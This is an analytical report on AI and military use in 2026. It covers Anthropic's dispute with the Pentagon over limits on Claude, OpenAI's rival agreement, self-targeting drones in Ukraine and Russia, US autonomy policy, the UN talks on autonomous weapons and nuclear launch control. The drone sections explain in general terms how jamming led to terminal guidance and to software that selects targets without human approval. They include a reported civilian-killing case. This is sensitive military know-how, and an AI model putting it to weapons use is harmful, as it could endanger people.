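Full courts seldom grant such requests, but in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects this one to succeed because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the dissent and the conflict with Lin's findings also help Anthropic. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November. Contractors cannot use Claude in their Pentagon work until it does.

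### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Sam Altman said his company had obtained the guarantees Anthropic had failed to get. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*, he said OpenAI would limit the use of ChatGPT for unmanned killing and mass surveillance through its own usage constraints rather than in the contract. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called this "safety theater".

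A contract clause gives a company a legal right to object, but Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon was complying. Constraints in the product can stop a forbidden use as it happens, but only if the company builds them and the customer cannot have them removed. If the Pentagon asked OpenAI to loosen its constraints, the company would have no contract clause to cite.

OpenAI's position also looks less secure after the September ruling. Katsas objected to a supplier training a model to refuse lawful tasks, and OpenAI would be doing the same if it blocked lawful military uses of ChatGPT. If the Pentagon accepts OpenAI's limits, either the limits block nothing the Pentagon wants to do or the Pentagon trusts OpenAI not to insist on them. Either way, the limits would do little to stop a future secretary who wanted an autonomous weapon.

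Hegseth's January instruction applies to every company that sells AI services to the Pentagon, so no rival could accept the standard term and also keep Anthropic's two limits in its contract. Hegseth claimed that many suppliers had never asked for any limits. But a group of employees at two suppliers, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity.

### What refusal cost

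The agreement that Anthropic put at risk was worth at most $100 million a year, but the designation threatened far more. In evidence to Lin's court, the company estimated that the full set of government measures would remove between 50% and 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and would cut its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. One partner, with a contract worth millions a year, replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its non-military work for the US Food and Drug Administration.

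Anthropic made these estimates as a litigant, to show a court how badly it needed protection. It also assumed that every measure would stay in force, but Lin blocked the broadest ones within a month. By September, according to Reuters, the company was saying that the designation had already cost it billions in lost business and damaged its reputation ahead of a planned public share sale.

The dispute does not seem to have scared off investors. The National Law Review notes that Katsas was sceptical about the damage to Anthropic's reputation because the company's valuation had reportedly climbed above $900 billion since the exclusion. A valuation covers the whole business, so it can rise while one part loses billions, and nobody knows how high it would have gone without the dispute. But the rise does show that the Pentagon's harshest available measure did not cripple the company, which Anthropic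 had told Lin's court it might do.

Refusing may even have won Anthropic some goodwill. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs reports that celebrities and civil libertarians took Anthropic's side, while OpenAI lost a senior executive, received a protest letter from employees and saw app removals jump by nearly 300%. Amodei hopes for this effect in a "race to the top". But a jump in removals may last only a few days, and OpenAI kept the military's business.

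Anthropic could also afford to refuse because the Pentagon was a small customer for a company of its size. A start-up that sells mainly to the armed forces would lose most of its income at once and might go bankrupt long before a court ruled on its case. Even Anthropic, with its lawyers and 15 supporting briefs, had no final ruling more than eight months after the designation. In the earlier two-firm example, a firm that restricts access loses only sales to its rival. The Pentagon could also scare away a firm's other customers, which makes restricting access much more expensive for its suppliers.

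Anthropic's refusal also offered only limited protection. Its terms applied only to Claude, so the Pentagon could still buy another model for the two prohibited uses.

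## Autonomous drones in Ukraine and the United States

Russia and Ukraine use drones that find their own targets with small programs trained to recognise objects such as trucks or fuel tanks. These drones do not need Claude or any other language model. The programs run on computers that cost a few hundred dollars, so a supplier who refuses a contract can do little to stop their use. In Ukraine, jamming has gradually moved decisions from the pilot to the drone. The Pentagon has drawn lessons from that war and spent much of 2026 reorganising itself to get such weapons faster.

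### How jamming moves decisions onto the drone

Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by radio while watching video from the drone's camera. To attack a truck, the pilot finds it, decides to hit it and flies the drone into it, so the video and control links both have to work until impact.

Remotely piloted drones often lose their radio link just before they reach the target. Jammers tend to be close to whatever they protect, so interference grows as the drone approaches, while the pilot's signal weakens with distance and behind trees and hills. When the link fails, the pilot loses the video feed and can no longer steer, and the drone usually misses.

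Terminal guidance is the first remedy. The pilot marks the truck on the screen while the picture is still clear. Software then follows the truck from one camera image to the next and steers towards it without a radio link. The software flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. The pilot has still chosen the truck, but can no longer call off the attack if a child steps out from behind it. The drone then resembles the fire-and-forget missiles that the Pentagon counts as "human in the loop".

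Jamming can also cut the link much earlier and block satellite navigation. Some drones therefore find their own way to a chosen place by comparing stored images of the terrain with live camera footage. But if the link is down when the drone arrives, nobody can use its camera to pick a target.

In the next step, software chooses a target by comparing the objects in view with the kinds it was trained to recognise, then steers the drone towards it. Somebody has chosen an area and a list of objects, but nobody has looked at this particular truck and decided to destroy it. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* explains that the International Committee of the Red Cross also draws the line where a person no longer chooses the specific target. A drone with terminal guidance can cross this line without new hardware, because it already carries a camera and a computer.

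### How much terminal guidance helps

Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to Ukraine's government, published the best-known figures in March 2025 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Her paper *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* puts the share of drones that hit their targets at around 10–20% without such software and around 70–80% with it.

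Bondar drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. The interviewees know these weapons well, but some also sell them. Part of the gain could come from better crews or easier targets. Ruling that out would require a trial in which the same crews flew both kinds of drone against similar targets under similar jamming. "Hit" is also a fairly loose term here, because according to the report, Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a specific point.

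The report's figures do not fit together perfectly either. It describes strikes as three to four times more likely to succeed, but a rise from 10–20% to 70–80% could be anything from a 3.5-fold to an eightfold increase. According to the report, one or two drones can now do a job that used to take eight or nine. This matches the hit rates, because an attacker needs about eight drones on average for one hit at 12%, and 1.3 at 75%. Neither this arithmetic check nor the news stories that repeat the 70–80% figure is a second measurement of the hit rate.

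The figures are best treated as informed estimates of a large improvement. A commander would want the software even if it only doubled the hit rate, because that would halve the number of drones needed. The estimates do not show that software chooses targets well, since Bondar found that people still decided whether to attack.

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Bondar estimated the armed forces wanted at least half of their 2025 drone purchases to have AI guidance, and it expected "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". That looks too high, because if half the drones became three or four times as likely to hit, the same number of drones would score 2 to 2.5 times as many hits.

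### Attacks that nobody approved

When her report came out, Bondar told Nover that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield (*In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). Later reports describe attacks without human approval. If those reports are accurate, one of the attacks happened before the interview.

| Place and date | Reported attack | Who reported it | Deaths |
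|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | A Turkish Kargu-2 quadcopter may have attacked by itself | United Nations panel of experts | None confirmed |
| Near Chasiv Yar, Ukraine, about mid-2024 | Ten quadcopters attacked whatever they recognised | The supplier of the technology | A few Russian soldiers, inferred afterwards |
| Crimea, 2026 | Ukrainian tests on fuel depots and military equipment | Ukraine's former defence minister | None reported |
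| Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, 6 July 2026 | A Russian drone flew to a petrol station to pick a target there | Ukrainian investigators and the New York Times | Three civilians |

The UN panel's 2021 report suggested only that the Kargu-2 might have operated autonomously in Libya, and nobody confirmed a death, as Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* points out. People still often cite the case as the first killing by an autonomous weapon. A pilot can also control a drone that is able to attack without a link, so finding one in a war zone does not show how its users flew it.

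The test near Chasiv Yar became public in June 2026, when the drone maker Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy described it to New Scientist. The quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to the front and then switched to what he called "Terminator" mode. After that, nobody could watch or intervene, and the software was set to attack any target it recognised in the area. Piloted drones sent afterwards showed that the targets included a truck and a couple of soldiers.

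According to HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο*, Kokhanovskyy did not oversee the test, and no video shows the attack. Soldiers found dead afterwards may have been killed by something else, since the front is full of artillery and other drones. Kokhanovskyy also makes drones for a living and told the story at a press event. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) sensibly treats the account as unconfirmed.

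Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits full autonomy in the last stage of an attack, and Kokhanovskyy said this is why the technology never spread. He added that officials were discussing with manufacturers whether to relax the rule. Yet La Nación's *Rusia prueba en Ucrania drones con IA* reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, defence minister until recently, said Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system in Crimea for several months. Either the ban does not cover tests or the government has already begun to loosen it.

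### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The Russian attack of 6 July is the best documented of these cases. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence that Ukrainian officers and forensic experts gave the New York Times. The Molniya drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. About six flew together, and none transmitted radio signals. Each recovered drone contained a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer. The computers were not encrypted, so the experts could read the stored terrain images and the code listing the kinds of object to attack.

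Nearly all of this comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in publicising Russian attacks on civilians. Reporters photographed the computers in two other wrecked drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed people. Still, the missing antennas and the radio silence are hard to explain if a pilot was in control. The software's intended target is less certain, though the investigators believe it was looking for propane tanks.

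Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and left the software to choose only which object to hit there. On the way, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. So the three people died because the drone flew badly on its way to a place that a person had selected. A pilot with a working link might have cleared the building, and might then have blown up the station's tanks. The term "fully autonomous" fairly describes the final choice of target, but it leaves out the operators' earlier decision to attack a petrol station.

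Zaporizhzhia's defenders have since put up about 240 miles of anti-drone netting. They have also propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, though the sheets probably wouldn't fool a human pilot.

### Russian and Chinese technology

Russia seems to have worked towards these drones for more than a year. Tom's Hardware reports the same Nvidia computer in the V2U, an attack drone in combat use since February 2025, and later in an upgraded Shahed long-range drone and a cruise missile. Russia tested self-targeting on the V2U before it began AI-guided test flights of the mass-produced Molniya in May 2026. The shared computer does not prove that all four weapons choose their own targets, because it can also run navigation or terminal guidance.

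Restricting the hardware would be difficult. Nvidia's cheapest modules cost $249, and US export controls on data-centre chips do not cover them. Nvidia says it does not sell the modules in Russia but cannot track them once they are resold.

These investigations reveal more about China as a supplier of drone parts than about its own weapons. The V2U's computer sat on a Chinese circuit board, and Ukraine has had to work around a Chinese ban on selling it important drone parts. Neither fact shows how much the Chinese armed forces let software decide.

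### Armed robots on the ground

In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. The ground robots carried machine guns and munitions, cleared mines and fired on the positions. Those that survived returned behind Ukrainian lines. CSIS calls it the first fully unmanned operation, but people controlled the robots remotely throughout.

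An army can therefore take soldiers out of an assault and still have people choose the targets. This requires operators and working links to the robots, but navigation and radio communication are both harder on the ground than in the air. A robot has to get around ditches and rubble, and any hill can block its signal. In early 2025, CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had barely begun to put autonomous navigation into ground robots. If they succeed, jamming will give them the same reason it gave drone makers to let the machine make the final decision.

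### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules on such weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. Under the directive, designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Autonomous weapons also need extensive testing, and Army Recognition reports that senior officials must review them before development and deployment unless an exemption applies.

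Nobody has formally defined "appropriate levels". US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague, because the right level depends on where and how forces use the weapon (Tan, 2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*). A crew with seconds to stop a missile, for example, may exercise its judgment only when it switches the system on.

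The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that existing policy required a human to authorise the engagement, but CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls him "simply wrong". The directive determines when a weapon needs extra scrutiny and, as Lawfare explains, neither bans nor permits any particular type. An official from the office that later rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that advocacy groups suspected the Pentagon of stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside it thought such weapons were forbidden.

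The deputy secretary of defence can waive most of that review "in cases of urgent military need", and in 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review or officials had waived it. Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledged that the update added design constraints and review requirements, but criticised its changes to key definitions.

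Under one such definition, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous only if its operator has selected a specific target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. Semi-autonomous weapons are generally exempt from the senior review. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation somebody spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks nearby, it is unclear whether a person selected those targets, or whether the commander is responsible for a mistake.

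A White House memorandum has since ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. This is probably the order to adopt AI faster that *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported on 8 June. The review was still under way when Tan wrote in late July, and it is not clear whether the Pentagon met its deadline. The latest version known to be public is from 2023. Tan reads it as showing that the US military does not currently authorise the use of any fully autonomous offensive weapon, but the Pentagon has never directly stated that it uses none.

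### The Pentagon reorganises

In the summer of 2026, Pete Hegseth created a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for unmanned systems, an office that oversees all Pentagon spending on drones and on defences against them. Williams (2026) reported the order at the start of July in *Under new management*, but a later Pentagon memo dated the office to June.

On 28 September Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of weapons that bring down drones. Commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon, according to the trade site ExecutiveGov. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. Lawyers should finish a weapons review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. One military service cannot repeat another's safety check on the same system unless a material change creates new risk.

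A corrected version of the guidance, dated 5 November, describes delays and denials as a "risk of inaction" that officials have to record. The correction was minor. It removed references to a particular deputy general counsel and sent completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser instead (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

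The memo covers only defences against drones, many of which are not autonomous, and does not change the rules on their operational use. It has a good reason, since a base that waits months for approval is unprotected in the meantime. But it also makes refusal more work for the official who refuses. Hegseth made a similar choice in his January memo on AI, which put the risk of slowness above the risk of imperfect alignment. Bengio and colleagues wanted developers of the most powerful AI systems to carry the burden of proof, but for these weapons, part of that burden now falls on the official who has doubts.

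On 30 September, two days after signing the memo, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which a four-star officer is to lead. It would be the twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that runs operations in one region or for one kind of task. Hegseth told troops at Quantico, Virginia, that war was changing too fast for the Pentagon's procedures to keep up, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

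The command is still mostly a plan. Hegseth's order, called Project Agincourt, gives the portfolio manager until 1 October 2027 to set out how to create it, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The president can create the command himself, but the Senate has to confirm its commander, and some of the budget powers Hegseth wants may need a new law. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command.

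The Army has moved sooner. On 1 October its acting secretary ordered it to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems by the 2028 financial year. "Autonomous" here includes vehicles that would only drive themselves, so none of this amounts to a decision to let weapons choose targets. But it does create offices, careers and budgets that depend on having more autonomous systems, and people in those jobs will rarely be the first to argue for cutting back.

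### Speed, soldiers' lives and the laws of war

Autonomy is easiest to justify in defence against missiles and swarms. Kokhanovskyy's company is developing a battery of 64 interceptor drones, to be run by two people, for defence against Shaheds, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Украинские дроны получили режим "Терминатор"*. The interceptors would launch automatically, but an operator would give the final command to destroy a target. If 64 attackers arrived together and each approval took five seconds, the two operators would need 2 minutes 40 seconds, in which a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers about 8 kilometres. They could approve a whole group at once, but then they would hardly have looked at each target. A mistake usually does little harm when the target is an unmanned drone, but the battery is also meant to shoot down helicopters, which carry people.

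Saving soldiers is an equally serious reason. Russia has far more troops than Ukraine, and CSIS calls the wish to replace people at the front an "existential necessity" for the Ukrainian armed forces. Software also cuts operator training to between 30 minutes and a day. But Ukraine gets much of this benefit from remote control and terminal guidance, with a person still choosing the target. Letting software choose the target helps most when the drone loses its link to the operator long before it arrives. Anthony King of the University of Exeter, quoted by Glavcom, thinks human control remains more effective at this stage of the war, as well as more ethical.

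Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the late 2000s that machines might one day obey the laws of war better than people do. Frightened soldiers shoot at a shape in a doorway because waiting could kill them. A robot has no life to protect, so it can be designed to hold fire until it has identified the target, even if that means losing the robot. It doesn't get angry when a friend dies, and it could record and report crimes by the soldiers around it. Arkin's standard is the conduct of real soldiers, who sometimes commit atrocities, and he has supported a moratorium on such weapons until they can do better.

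No drone reported from Ukraine comes close to the machine Arkin has in mind. A program that recognises trucks and soldiers does not necessarily recognise a soldier who is trying to surrender, and Russian soldiers have surrendered on a battlefield where they saw only drones. Kokhanovskyy said that in "Terminator" mode, everything the drones found in the area would die. A drone without fear or anger will also still carry out bad orders. The one sent to Zaporizhzhia flew towards a petrol station because its operators had programmed it to.

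Arkin could answer that better software would fix the first of these problems. Testers would then have to show that the fix works against an enemy who is trying to fool the software. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* argues that this is hardest for weapons that keep learning after deployment, since they may no longer behave as they did in testing. The drones used so far do not learn in flight, but CSIS reports that their recognition software needs continuous updates to keep up with new camouflage and decoys. A careful army would therefore have to retest the weapon after each important update, while the enemy was already changing its camouflage.

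## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Ukraine's ban on full autonomy and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 are national rules that either government can relax on its own. A treaty would be harder to change, and governments have discussed one in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years developing an international instrument, but they did not agree that it should be binding.

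### A forum in which one state can block

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Separate protocols to the treaty cover particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to the Turkish news site Anews.

The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The same few governments tend to object. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the states that have most often blocked talks on a binding treaty.

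A new protocol would bind only the states that joined it, so a government that disliked it could let it pass and stay out. But if the government blocks the protocol, there is no common standard that others could criticise it for ignoring.

### From expert meetings to an agreed text

Autonomous weapons reached the UN's agenda in late 2013. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held informal expert meetings in each of the next three years and set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Progress was slow. After a week of talks in 2018, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted 26 countries in favour of a complete ban and named Russia, the United States, South Korea, Israel and Australia as the main opponents of formal negotiations, according to Mercado Militar's *Potencias bloquean conversaciones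 formales sobre los "robots asesinos"*.

The group's 2019 guiding principles affirm that international law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. They do not specify what a person must do before or during an attack. At the December 2021 review conference, members could agree only to recognise these principles and send the subject back to the experts, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*.

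In 2023 members gave the group the more definite task of writing the elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, drafted a text and revised it over 30 days of formal meetings in three years.

Supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, which can adopt resolutions by majority vote. On 2 December 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3 (Belarus, North Korea and Russia), with 15 abstentions. But the resolution asked for little, and led to a two-day meeting in New York in May 2025, which officials from 96 countries attended. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).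 Neither resolution obliges a state to limit its weapons.

Support grew in Geneva too. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reported that 42 states said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of in den Bosch's text. By August 2026, more than 70 states had said so, including 66 of the convention's members, just over half of them, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

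The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch presented it to a preparatory meeting the following week. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* includes an automatic transcript of that meeting. He said the report describes what an autonomous weapon is, requires control and human judgement, and contains measures on risk and accountability. Austria's delegate welcomed the report but complained that a few delegations had demanded last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been removed.

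### Prohibit some weapons and regulate the rest

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), many states and the main campaign groups want a treaty in two parts. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, including those whose effects they cannot predict. It would restrict other autonomous weapons without banning them. As early as 2021, the ICRC said that most states were ready to give up the weapons that pose unacceptable risks and to limit the others.

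In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) proposes restricting the permitted weapons to "military objectives by nature", meaning targets that are military in themselves, such as tanks and missile launchers. A farmhouse can become a lawful target while soldiers are firing from it, but a drone's software may not detect that they have left. Under this rule, a ship could keep its automatic defences against missiles, but an army could not release drones to hunt soldiers, as one supplier says happened near Chasiv Yar, or let them select the fuel tanks at an ordinary petrol station as targets.

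The two prohibitions have different justifications. The ban on unpredictable weapons is about reliability, so engineers might one day build an autonomous weapon predictable enough to fall outside it. The ban on targeting people would be permanent. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, calls letting an algorithm decide who lives or dies a moral red line, and told NPR that this is "not something that you can fix with better technology" (reported in Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026)). Ronald Arkin thinks robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than frightened soldiers do. He could accept the first ban until the technology improves, but he would have little reason to accept the second if it meant more civilian deaths.

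### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The December 2025 version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally defines an autonomous weapon as a system that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Some delegations wanted the definition to depend on a weapon's intended purpose. Hours before the group adopted its report, in den Bosch said for the record that the group had not accepted this and that only the weapon's capability matters, according to another automatic United Nations transcript.

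If the rules cover weapons based on what they can do, a manufacturer cannot escape them by selling a drone as remotely piloted when it can also find and attack targets by itself. But the rules would then also cover drones that soldiers nearly always pilot themselves. Strict rules would therefore affect more of an army's equipment, which gives governments more reason to keep the rules loose.

In den Bosch also explained how the definition applies to a weapon that attacks a group of targets. It excludes a weapon limited to a particular formation of vehicles that the people planning the attack have identified. It includes a weapon that is given only a category, such as tanks, and determines which ones to attack. This resembles the Pentagon's exception for a "specific target group" and has the same weakness if the formation scatters.

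Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the definition is only descriptive and does not settle later discussions, so governments may well reopen the definition.

### How much control is meaningful

Almost nobody at the Geneva talks argues against human control of autonomous weapons. Russia's delegate called it an important part of complying with the law, but added that each state should choose what form it takes. A state could then say it has human control over a swarm that an officer switches on and never monitors.

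Campaigners ask for "meaningful human control", which implies that a person understands what the weapon will do and can limit or stop it, rather than just pressing a button. The United States has long preferred the looser wording of the Pentagon's directive, "appropriate levels of human judgment". In 2025 the experts argued over a compromise, "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The text of September 2026 refers to control and human judgement, and Türkiye stated that these words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon.

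Türkiye has a point about constant control, because a treaty that required a person to approve every shot would outlaw most automatic missile defences, which few campaigners are trying to do. Negotiators could instead limit the area in which a weapon operates, how long it runs and what it may attack. An officer can set such limits before launch, and they still work after jamming cuts the radio link.

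### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's members hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh ran from 16 to 20 November 2026. Before it, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots wanted members to finish a new protocol within a year, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

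On the first day Russia objected to the agenda. The United States then proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines, Alabama Public Radio reported. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and diplomats spent the last night arguing over a few words, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. One was "negotiate". The conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said some delegations would not accept it, so members settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The talks finished after four in the morning on 21 November.

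The experts now have until the end of 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Since the convention still works by consensus, any state that opposed binding rules this year can block them again in 2028. The procedural disputes also prevented members from formally reviewing how well states follow the existing protocols.

Accounts differ on who weakened the outcome. Reuters attributes it to Russia's opposition, but also lists the United States and Israel as opponents of binding rules. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, says activists accused both Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, but mostly blamed Russia for that week's obstruction. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026)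 blames Russia, the United States and Israel. These accounts are compatible if Russia did most to hold up the proceedings while all three resisted a binding text. The blame is hard to divide more exactly because any one of them could have prevented agreement, and much of the bargaining took place in meetings closed to outside observers.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could focus on either what it achieved or what it lacked. António Guterres, the secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Nakamitsu said one was still possible and urged countries to start work the following Monday. Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International said governments were only postponing the problem. A diplomat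 whose country supports new laws told Reuters the agreement was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

Nakamitsu's view is reasonable if we compare the outcome with 2021, when members set the experts no concrete goal. They now have an agreed text to build on and a deadline. The two years are also closer to the one year campaigners wanted than to the five the United States proposed. But the main disagreement was over whether the rules would be binding, and the campaigners got only a postponement of that decision.

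### Why some states resist

Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that existing international law fully covers autonomous weapons. He saw no convincing case for new restrictions and said the weapons could make war less harmful. In 2021 the United States said a non-binding text would help clarify what the law already requires. Existing law prohibits attacks on civilians, and a government that ignores that ban would probably ignore a new protocol too.

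Existing law requires commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to take precautions. But a commander who releases an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, or when, so even one who wants to obey the law may not know how. Austria warned that without common rules, each country will settle such questions in its own way.

For years, opponents could also argue that a treaty was premature because governments had not agreed on what it would regulate. Stern noted in 2021 that the scope of any limits was unclear, partly because AI has both civilian and military uses. This objection is weaker now that all the members have accepted a working definition.

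The fear that rivals would cheat is harder to answer. Diplomats warned that a ban would do little if only countries that did not make the weapons joined it, according to Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021). If the producers did join, each would still want proof that the others were complying. Inspectors would need to see the drones' software, but Türkiye has already said that the experts' report does not require anyone to share source code or training data.

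### What the ban on blinding lasers suggests

A ban is possible even though the talks require consensus. In 1995 members of the same convention adopted a protocol that prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Russia, China and the United States have all joined it, and the ban came before any army had used such weapons widely.

The ban on blinding lasers took little away from armed forces. They could keep the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs, and they had other ways to disable an enemy soldier. A state that obeyed the ban would not have lost a war because its rival cheated. Negotiators could also define the weapon by its design purpose, since a laser built to blind people differs from one built to measure distances.

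Autonomous weapons differ in each of these respects. An army could lose battles if it gave up drones that can attack despite jamming. The experts rejected a definition based on purpose. Ukraine and Russia have reportedly used such weapons already, so a treaty would have to take them away from armies at war.

The proposed ban on targeting people comes closest to the laser protocol. It is narrow, it reflects a widely shared moral objection, and it would let armies keep their missile defences and anti-tank weapons. But armies would give up more than they did under the laser ban, because attacking infantry is one of the main uses of small drones in Ukraine. The ban would also be hard to verify, since a developer can train software that recognises trucks to recognise soldiers too.

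If the convention fails again, supporters can negotiate elsewhere. Campaigners took this route to win treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, and Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly as a place to start. Willing states could then agree on strict rules without Russia's or America's permission and put pressure on the others to follow. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty, so a treaty on autonomous weapons made this way might begin without the states building most of them.

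## Nuclear weapons and the human decision to launch

The United States resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva, but since 2022 it has promised to keep people in control of its nuclear weapons. Britain, France, China and India have made similar statements. Rival powers have not stated a limit so plainly on any other kind of access. But their promises cover different steps between a warning and a launch, and outsiders cannot check any of them.

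### Five stages

A nuclear alert can pass through five stages. In the warning stage, satellites detect the heat of missile engines, and radars later track the missiles. Officers then assess whether the signal is genuine, how many missiles are coming and where they will land. Advisers tell the leader what the options are. The leader decides whether to launch, and if the leader gives the order, crews authenticate it and launch.

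Computers have done much of the detection and tracking since the Cold War. A ballistic missile steers itself after launch and cannot be recalled. Language models could most easily be used at the advice stage, because they can summarise reports and draft options quickly. Payne (2026) writes in *AI Arms and Influence* that defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring how AI might support decisions in a crisis.

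The Soviet Union went furthest towards automating the launch. It built Perimeter, which Westerners call the Dead Hand, to make retaliation possible even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, leaders would switch the system on during a crisis, and it would then check for nuclear explosions and for a loss of contact with the high command. If it found both, it would give a few officers in a deep bunker the power to launch. People would still make the decision, but they would know very little about what was happening. The head of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

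### What governments have promised

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Joe Biden repeated the policy in an October 2024 memorandum, as Liang (2024) reports in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*.

The following month, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

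The Biden–Xi statement is narrower than the Western one. The Western promise includes "informing" a decision, so it also covers warning, assessment and advice, at least where those are "critical". China and the United States promised only that a person would decide. A government could let software assess an attack, pick the targets and write the only recommendation, and still keep that promise as long as a leader approved the launch.

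In the US defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress adopted a related policy that the use of AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision.

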